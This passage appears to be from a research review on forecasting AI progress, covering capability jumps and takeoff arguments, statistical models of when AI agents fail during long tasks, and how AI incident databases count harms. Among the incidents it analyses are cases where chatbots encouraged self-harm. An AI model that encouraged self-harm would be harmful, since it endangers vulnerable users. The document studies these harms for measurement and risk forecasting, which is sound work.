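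There are good reasons to suspect that accumulated advances arrived in a batch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem, and then applied its saved-up research and computing power within a few months. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim that it is definitely true.

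Anthropic's record fits that reading. After *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR also cautions that the two companies measured loss on different data, so their curves are not directly comparable. The next year should help settle the question. If the change of slope lasts, OpenAI's loss will fall by about another 0.156 by November 2027. If it was a batch, the fall should be closer to the yearly average since 2022, about 0.04.

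Measures of overall capability don't show the break in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's changed trend in early 2026. Capability can also rise while loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A forecast of "the next capability jump" therefore has to specify which metric it uses.

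### Has progress begun to level off?

Ge and colleagues fitted METR's time horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. They estimated that the curve's inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, was June 6, 2025, which would mean that the slowdown had already begun. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise this error, which depends mostly on the few longest horizons, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

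The simple sigmoid makes a prediction that Epoch AI's results contradict. If the horizon is $h(t)=\gamma\,\sigma(kt+c)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard sigmoid and $\gamma$ the ceiling, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log h = k\,(1-\sigma(kt+c)).$$

This growth rate falls throughout, reaching half its original value at the inflection point. The logarithm of the time horizon should therefore have been flattening well before June 2025, but Epoch AI found that it had become steeper.

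Ge and colleagues also propose a better model, in which overall capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In this model, reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, and overall capability stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. There has been no obvious plateau since then. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The rapid improvement counts against an early levelling-off, but a few months is too short a period to reject the model.

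The model is useful for thinking about jumps because it treats progress as a series of technologies that each improve rapidly and then level off. Ge and colleagues prove that progress of this kind can look exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving. However, the proof assumes that they arrive at equal intervals, so it can't be used to predict whether the next one will arrive on time.

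### The overhang argument

People who expect sudden gains in AI often say that there is an "overhang", meaning a stock of something useful that developers can't yet exploit. The argument has four premises:

1. An input such as computing power keeps growing while part of it goes unused.
2. Progress is waiting for one missing piece, such as a better training method.
3. The missing piece arrives all at once.
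4. Developers can then put the stored input to use immediately.

Transatlantic flight met all four. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean at its speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. Aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner and was 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military payload. Anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have anticipated the crossing. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, whose range required a speed far above any aircraft's.

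For AI, the first premise is doubtful, because leading developers rarely leave chips idle. Mowshowitz observes that when pretraining stalled at OpenAI, progress came from reinforcement learning and reasoning models instead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs to keep scaling them up at the same pace. Pretraining improvements may well have accumulated unused, but overall capability kept improving without them. This could be why their release showed up so clearly in the loss and not at all in the capability indices. Developers do seem to have room for larger runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations each, often far less. But chips that are not training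 one model can run experiments or serve customers.

Reasoning models are a better candidate for the missing piece. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that METR's trend sped up because developers quickly raised the computing power for reinforcement learning towards the level they already used for pretraining. If the speed-up ended once the two were level, it would be a small overhang, bringing the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total.

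Developers also need time to use the stored gain. The largest training runs take three to four months each, according to gw, and a developer may scale up in several stages. This is fast compared with most technologies, but it spreads the gain over a few releases.

The argument matters most for proposals to pause AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and hold at each one until they understand and can monitor their models better. Lorica summarises two objections from Anthropic, that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. These other inputs would keep growing during a pause in pretraining.

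The size of the jump at the end of a pause depends on how those inputs respond. Suppose developers' stock of chips doubles every year and a two-year pause limits the size of training runs. When the pause ends, runs could be four times as large as before. If the pause makes chips a worse investment and the stock grows by only 20% a year, runs could be 1.44 times as large. Even the fourfold jump would only return run sizes to the path they would have followed without the pause. Catching up isn't guaranteed. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The cathedral that surpassed them in 1311 was less than 20% taller, despite the engineering knowledge people had gained in the meantime.

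Even if every premise holds, an overhang makes the next jump larger as time passes, but not necessarily more likely. Suppose the missing idea has a 20% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before, and the unused input doubles annually. After five years, the jump would be 16 times as large as after one year, but the chance of it happening in the next year would still be 20%. Some seismologists thought Parkfield worked similarly, with longer waits producing larger earthquakes.

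For the hazard to accumulate, the growing stock would also have to make the discovery more likely. It plausibly does, since cheap computing power may let researchers try more ideas. But a renewal model also needs the hazard to fall after the jump. A new training method does not use up chips the way an earthquake uses up strain, so the chips remain available for testing the next idea. If the hazard rises with computing power, it has no reason to reset after a jump, so a changing-rate Poisson process describes it better.

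### The case for gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual progress. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at something valuable, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Many developers are competing, and the slightly worse system is already worth having, so each new system should improve only a little on the last.

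AI Impacts' data give this some support. Metrics that roughly measured the purpose of an activity, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps per trend, and none of those jumps equalled a century of progress at the previous rate. Jumps were far more common in features that few people were trying to maximise. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was enormous, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years.

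Christiano's argument is weakest for technologies where a slightly worse version is worth almost nothing. An aeroplane that can fly 1,500 miles is no use for a 1,600-mile Atlantic crossing, and a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass. His view and the overhang argument differ mainly on whether AI has important thresholds of this kind. A system that could do nine tenths of a researcher's job would already be very valuable, so AI research as a whole probably has no such threshold, though some individual tasks may.

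Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating from existing abilities is a poor guide to tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. In 2016, a prominent list of what AI could and could not do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil expects many more abilities to emerge suddenly over a decade. These sudden gains can still add up to a smooth overall trend. If an index averages 100 skills, and each goes from 0 to 100 points at an independent random moment over five years, the index rises by 20 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4. But a single change that brought many skills at once would make the index jump, as reasoning models did.

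### When AI speeds up AI research

A third possibility is that each advance brings the next one sooner because AI systems do part of the research. This resembles the clustering in the earlier Hawkes example, where the branching ratio was 0.5 and each event led, directly or indirectly, to one more on average. With a ratio of 0.9, each advance would lead to nine more on average, and at 1 or above the process would sustain itself.

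The usual Hawkes process doesn't quite fit here, because its extra hazard fades with time, while a good research tool remains useful. If every advance instead permanently raised the rate of further advances by 10%, advances that started 12 months apart on average would be about six months apart after seven advances. Growing investment could easily produce the same pattern, so shrinking gaps alone are not evidence of feedback.

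Direct evidence about research speed is more useful, and METR publishes some in its *Notes*. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa uses this figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The pace of progress may not double, because experiments also need computing power.

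METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access to the company's data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the assessment's capability graph and thinks a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits it quite well. dprkay expected this pattern if the new models were helping Anthropic's researchers, but Epoch AI found the same pattern when reasoning models arrived in 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

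nostalgebraist uses the same similarity to argue against feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one speed-up of about the same size, and nobody attributes OpenAI's in 2024 to AI researchers. Anthropic's later one may simply be the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year or so afterwards. This is a strong objection to reading feedback into the capability trend so far. It does not rule out feedback that is still too weak to see there, and the faster fall in OpenAI's loss, which came after both speed-ups, could be an early sign of it as well as a batch.

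### Are there enough jumps to choose a model?

The models differ most in what they predict for the period just after a jump.

| Model | Chance of another jump soon afterwards | Gaps between jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | The same as at any other time | Many short, a few long; aperiodicity near 1 |
| Accumulating hazard | Low at first, then rising | Hardly any short ones; aperiodicity well below 1 |
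| Feedback that fades | High at first, then falling | Bursts and long pauses; aperiodicity above 1 |
| Feedback that lasts | Permanently higher than before | Shorter after each jump |

If jumps followed a Brownian passage time model with an aperiodicity of 0.5, a forecaster who already knew the mean gap would need about seven gaps, on average, to favour that model over the memoryless one by 20 to 1. A forecaster who had to estimate the mean would need more. However, a single very short gap between two genuine jumps would be nearly decisive evidence against this form of accumulation. The chance that a gap is less than a tenth of the mean is about 1 in 90 million under the Brownian model, compared with almost 10% under the memoryless model.

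The historical data contain few gaps between jumps on the same metric. AI Impacts found 20 clear jumps across 16 trends, which leaves only four such gaps. Including less certain jumps adds a few more. The altitude record for man-made objects jumped in 1784, 1803, 1918, 1942, 1944 and 1957. These five gaps have an aperiodicity of 1.3, which weakly suggests clustering, but the V-2 rocket made two of the jumps, and progress was plainly faster in the twentieth century.

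There is even less data for AI. Epoch AI's index has had only one clear break since 2022, in 2024, so there is no completed interval between breaks to measure. Treating each company separately adds Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, but if both companies were adopting the same technique, the time between their speed-ups measures how fast that technique spread. Lowering the threshold for a jump would add more jumps, but many would be smaller than the measurement error.

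## How an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a task

Failures are much more common than capability jumps. Evaluators can give an AI agent hundreds of tasks and repeat each one several times, so they should be able to tell whether the risk of failure stays constant, falls or builds up as the agent works. Most of the debate relies on METR's time-horizon data, which are less suited to this question than they appear.

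### The clock is human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths. The curve has the form

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $h$ is the agent's time horizon (the length at which it succeeds half the time) and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls with length. METR calls the curve logistic because it is a logistic function of $\log t$.

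A "minute" in this research is therefore a minute of human work, not of the agent's running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work unattended for two hours. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete about four of eight separate one-hour tasks, but it is far less likely to complete a single eight-hour task.

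The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. Of the 228, 31 are rated at eight hours or more, but people were timed on only five of those, and the other 26 ratings are estimates. In May 2026, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the suite cannot be used to determine the shape of the curve for the strongest agents.

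### Ord's half-life model

In 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the simplest possible explanation for the decline in success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the chance of success is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this to one half at $t=h$ gives $\lambda=\ln 2/h$, and so

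$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

The time horizon is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord suggests that tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the task. If each of $N$ subtasks succeeds independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^N$. At 99% per subtask, the chance of success falls to 50% after 69 subtasks. At 99.5%, that takes 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The subtasks can differ in length, provided that the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on its total length. The model also implies that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

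If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough to 32% given the noise. Ord claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant on this set of tasks, and called for a formal comparison with other curves.

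Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. The human data are therefore even further from a constant hazard than Ord reported.

### Hamilton's Weibull analysis

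Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data in January 2026 with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t)=\exp\left(-(\lambda t)^{\kappa}\right),$$

whose hazard is $\kappa\lambda(\lambda t)^{\kappa-1}$. If $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's model. Below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the elapsed task length doubles.

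The table compares success rates when the horizon is one hour in every case. The logistic curve is set to have the same slope at one hour as the Weibull curve with $\kappa=0.6$.

| Curve | Six-minute task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, $\kappa=0.6$ | 84% | 9% |
| Weibull, $\kappa=0.37$ (as for people) | 74% | 22% |
| Logistic | 87% | 15% |

So a lower $\kappa$ is not simply better. It means more successes on long tasks but also more failures on short ones.

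Ord changed position within weeks. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* notes that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well, but Ord was persuaded because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every model. Hamilton's comparison of the Weibull with METR's logistic curve was much closer. Each curve fitted better for seven AI models, and a pooled analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR (2026) later tested several curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents did best, and the Weibull did about as well as most of the other logistic versions.

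The choice of model matters most for very reliable work. Ord puts the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and the data cannot show which is right. In another note, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

### Recovery or differences in difficulty?

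The falling hazard in METR's curve is not evidence that agents overcome problems as they go, although Hamilton took it as a sign of this. The same curve would appear if agents never recovered from anything and some tasks were riskier per minute than others. Pooling data from Proschan's aircraft made a constant hazard look like a falling one in the same way. Hamilton's interpretation is still plausible. If it is right, people would be even better at overcoming problems, because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

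Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less, and any logistic curve with $\beta$ of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. In Zhao's model of tasks that share a Weibull shape $k$ but differ in difficulty, a fitted $\kappa$ of 0.6 shows only that $k$ is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could fall, stay constant or rise. When Zhao simulated constant-hazard tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53.

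METR's tasks vary in difficulty even when they are of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks rated at 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have ended the same way on only about 3% of those tasks.

Other features of the data also flatten the curve. Nguyen and Fithian showed that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones, so the hazard appears to be very low over that range, whatever happens during a run. Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that only 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. These errors mix up shorter and longer tasks, which makes success appear to fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

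Agents also occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to show only successes, the fitted curve became much steeper, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved. Such failures would also lower $\kappa$. Ord points out that the human data combine people of different ability, which could make the hazard appear to fall even if each person's hazard were constant.

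### Ududec's alternative model

Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute had already tried to separate the effects of agents and tasks. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, divides a task into $n$ necessary steps. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of doing step $i$ well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough, then

$$P(\text{success})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(-\log\pi_i)\right).$$

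Each term $-\log\pi_i$ is the "surprisal" of getting through that step, and the sum of these terms acts as the cumulative hazard. Ududec assumes that this sum grows roughly as a power of task length, and models its logarithm using an agent effect, a task effect, a length term and noise. A power of 1 corresponds to a constant hazard, and a power below 1 to a Weibull curve with $\kappa$ below 1. Unlike in those two models, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

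Ududec had noticed a pattern in the errors of METR's logistic model: groups of AI models did better or worse than it predicted on the same tasks. The new model removed that pattern, but a similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, and Ududec does not know why. The new model may also explain why 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at the same rate, which had puzzled Ududec too. If the power is the same for every agent, the ratio between the two horizons is fixed, so they must double at the same rate. But the model cannot show whether agents recover from errors, because it does not define the steps in a task and nobody observed them.

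### What repeated runs can show

Running an agent several times on the same task provides information that a single run does not. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks. On a one-hour task with hazard $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that two separate runs both succeed is $e^{-\lambda}\times e^{-\lambda}=e^{-2\lambda}$, which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a two-hour task with the same hazard. This holds for every $\lambda$, and so for the average, so the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the single-run success rate at two hours.

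More generally, Zhao shows that the match comes at $2^{1/k}$ hours, which is 3.2 hours for a falling hazard ($k=0.6$) and 1.4 hours for a rising one ($k=2$).

In Zhao's main analyses of METR's individual runs, this method did not clearly show a falling hazard for any AI model. The 95% intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five of the leading models in the older dataset and for nine out of ten in the newer one, but for none in the newer dataset when Zhao kept only tasks on which people had been timed. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data, in which the horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard within tasks would make it four times shorter, so this result also suggests a rising hazard, with $k$ about 1.6.

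These results depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous answer by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to complete either 24 or 48 steps, with the first 24 the same in both tasks. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long runs. For gpt-oss-20b, another open model, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points.

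Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. If METR's longer tasks also have more material to read at the start, they could be harder from the first minute. The hazard estimated from repeated runs would then rise even if the actual hazard stayed constant throughout each task. Hamilton's falling hazard and the rising one from repeated runs may therefore both differ from the actual hazard during a task.

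### Recording when a run goes wrong

METR scores only the finished task, so its data do not show when a run failed. A better experiment would check at several points whether each run was still on course, and would repeat each task enough times to compare early and late failures on the same task. Differences in difficulty between tasks could then not be mistaken for recovery.

Zhao's arithmetic chains allow this comparison because every step can be checked. If the hazard is constant or falling, one run should get all 48 steps right at least as often as two separate runs both get their first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, the single run succeeded about 50 percentage points less often than the pair. For gpt-oss-20b, at 96 steps, the gap was 13 points. The risk was therefore higher in the second half for at least some of the chains, and this finding does not depend on comparing tasks of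 different lengths.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer. The failure rate fell to about that of a short task. This looks like the reset in a renewal model, and it suggests splitting long jobs where someone can verify the result. But the new task also had shorter lists, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from that or from removing the model's earlier reasoning.

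For agents that act over many steps, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a usable method. It records the step at which an agent ends its run by making a claim, and treats runs still going at step 20 as unfinished, much as AI Impacts treated open conjectures. It then models the hazard for agent $i$ at step $t$ as

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+X_i^{T}\beta,$$

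where $X_i$ describes the agent and the experimental conditions, and $\beta$ gives their effects. Because each step has its own $\alpha_t$, the hazard can rise, fall or do both.

Applying this to ordinary work requires a rule for when a run has failed. Suppose an agent misreads a file at step 10 and submits a wrong answer at step 200. The first error came at step 10, but if the agent could have caught it at step 150, the run could still have succeeded until then. An analyst who records only first errors will miss recoveries, and the final result alone doesn't show when the run failed.

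### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's own mistakes are the most likely thing to accumulate during a task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation". For example, an agent might leave a filter out of a database query early on, then base hours of analysis on the resulting table. That analysis can be wrong even if it is consistent throughout.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether errors make further errors more likely. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Accuracy fell as the turns went on, even though the researchers judged each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total did not count against a later correct addition.

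Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although the largest were almost unaffected. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even for the larger models. They also report signs of the same effect in more realistic agent tests.

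An agent's risk of failure can depend on its history in two ways. If its accuracy falls even when it has made no errors, the risk accumulates with the amount of work done. If errors make further errors more likely, the pattern is closer to clustering, because the risk rises after a mistake. Only accumulation would make an agent more likely to fail after hours of work without an error.

The second effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every previous answer was wrong. They seemed to work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Risk still rose in Zhao's models, which also reasoned but had to complete the whole chain in a single response. Reasoning may therefore stop mistakes in one turn from causing mistakes in later ones, without stopping risk from rising within a very long response. Both experiments used simple artificial tasks and models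 well behind today's best, so the size of either effect in current agents is unknown.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, a longer and more realistic test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovers. There is no clear connection between these breakdowns and how much of the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) is full. This counts against memory gradually filling up as the cause, but it doesn't establish a constant hazard, since something else could be building up.

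*ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment pointed out, though often after a lot of trial and error. They were worse at remembering details without a prompt. One construction job required 37 pieces and hundreds of gathering and hauling actions. Agents tended to keep track of work that had a progress counter, but could forget a final step that had none. The hazard may therefore fall during parts of a job that give clear feedback and rise towards the end, when the agent has to remember an instruction from hundreds of actions earlier. A single $\kappa$ for the whole task would not show this fall and rise.

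## Major AI incidents: counts, exposure and clustering

Forecasts of major AI incidents rely on databases compiled mostly from news reports, because a fatal robotaxi crash can't be rerun to measure how often it happens, the way evaluators rerun a task to measure how often an agent fails it. Forecasters need to know what those databases count before they ask whether incidents accumulate or cluster.

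### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers submit articles, and editors group them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had supplied most of its submissions. The other main source is the OECD's monitor. Its software gathers clusters of news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and unrelated stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

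Duplication explains part of the difference. The OECD monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it can count a follow-up story a week later as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

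Both databases also miss most harm. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half the incidents reaching each of these six stages got through, one in 64 would be recorded. If 60% got through each stage instead, the count would roughly triple without any change in the amount of harm. Sudden, dramatic events that happen to English speakers are the most likely to be recorded, and slow or diffuse harms are the least likely.

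### Separating use, harm and reporting

The expected number of recorded incidents in period $t$ is

$$\mu_t = x_t\,h_t\,r_t,$$

where $x_t$ is exposure, $h_t$ is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and $r_t$ is the share that reaches the database. If use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter and the reported share rises by half, the count more than doubles even though each use has become safer.

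Statisticians usually correct for exposure with a regression such as

$$\log\mu_t=\log x_t+\beta_0+\beta_1 t.$$

The exposure term has a fixed coefficient of one, so $\beta_1$ describes the trend in recorded incidents per unit of use. That trend still reflects changes in both harm and reporting. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try to separate the two for deepfakes by adding Google search volume as a measure of public attention. They measure exposure by the number of people who had bookmarked the code of eight deepfake tools, giving older bookmarks less weight. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period they identified, yet the adjusted rate was close to its long-run average. Bookmarks are a crude measure of use, so this could mean that risk per use had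 returned to normal or that bookmarks had grown faster than actual use.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler procedure for cases with poor data. The analyst first writes a question specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and the period covered. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods and compares their growth. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, the problem is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, it is "mitigating". If exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "receding" otherwise. If the data cannot support even an order-of-magnitude estimate, the analyst does not classify the problem.

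For chatbots and self-harm, they estimate that American users had about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Total harm, measured as the number of conversations with a harmful response, grew 1.7-fold from 2.4 million to 4 million, while harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they assign a 59% probability to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to "unclassifiable". However, they calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the rate of undesired responses that OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT, and they applied that rate to every company's chatbots. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes directly from OpenAI's reported rate, and the incident databases do not independently confirm it.

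### Event dates, report dates and entry dates

An incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when the press reported it and when an editor added it to the database. Waiting times calculated from the reporting or database dates can show patterns that are absent from the timing of the incidents themselves.

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Only 41 of the first 122 listed in Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* have event dates in those three months, and another, a wrongful arrest, dates from June 2021. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated videos around an election led Atherton, an editor of the database, to search local coverage and work backwards. Twelve of those 15 have consecutive numbers, so they look like a burst by entry date, but the events run from August 2025 to May 2026. Atherton warns readers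 not to treat such groups as measures of how often harm occurs.

Reporting delays also make recent incident counts too low. If $F(d)$ is the share of incidents normally reported within $d$ days, the usual correction, called nowcasting, divides the count for a recent period by $F$ for the time since then. Abraham and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the delays for autonomous vehicles. With delays measured in days, their parameters give a median of 17 days, but only 59% of reports arrive within 30 days and 82% within 180. Three known incidents from a month ago would therefore suggest about five. The correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, which fails when an editor works through a backlog.

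A renewal model is especially vulnerable to reporting delays. If the latest incident is still unreported, the forecaster measures the elapsed time from an earlier one and expects the next incident sooner than the model would otherwise imply.

### The autonomous vehicle record

Autonomous vehicles offer the best chance to check a database against other records, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and to report their mileage annually. Abraham and colleagues found 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database for the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. That is 0.586 a month. Under a constant-rate Poisson model, the probability of an empty month is

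$$e^{-75/128}\approx 55.7\%.$$

The model predicts about 71 empty months, and there were 73, or 57.0%. The gap is well within what chance would produce. Other models that produce 75 incidents on average can be compared in the same way:

| Model | Empty months |
|---|---|
| Constant-rate Poisson | 55.7% |
| Poisson with a rate that grows 3.5-fold over the period | 56.8% |
| Renewal model with an aperiodicity of 0.5 | about 44% |
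| Actual record | 57.0% |

The record is evidence against a strongly regular sequence of incidents, but the share of months without an incident is a poor way to tell a steady rate from a changing one. A growing rate fits at least as well as a constant one and is the better description. When Abraham and colleagues fitted a trend to the monthly counts, the rate rose by 44% about every 37 months, or about 3.5-fold over the whole period.

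Abraham and colleagues estimate that mileage grew even more, by roughly a hundredfold. If both figures are right, recorded incidents per mile fell to about a thirtieth of their initial level, because vehicles became safer, the press lost interest in minor crashes, or both.

Selective media coverage can also hide memory. Suppose monthly collisions are clustered, with a variance $D$ times their mean, and each collision independently has a probability $p$ of entering the database. The recorded counts then have a variance of $1+p(D-1)$ times their mean. If $D=3$ and $p=1/20$, this ratio is 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from the ratio of 1 for a Poisson process. The ratio for the 75 incidents was 1.2. Pooling several fleets can also hide memory, just as combining earthquakes from several faults in one lake-bed record can.

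The choice between event date and report date makes a large difference here too. Elsewhere in the paper, the variance is 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently in counts based on reports. The 75 incidents had 565 reports. A forecaster who used those counts would see extreme clustering, while the event dates show almost none. The trend also rises by event date but falls by report date.

### Comparing the database with mandatory records

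Abraham and colleagues then checked whether the database at least showed when risk was high. They sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "endemic unmitigated", once using the database and once using California's collision reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two classifications achieve:

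$$\kappa=\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}\approx 0.062.$$

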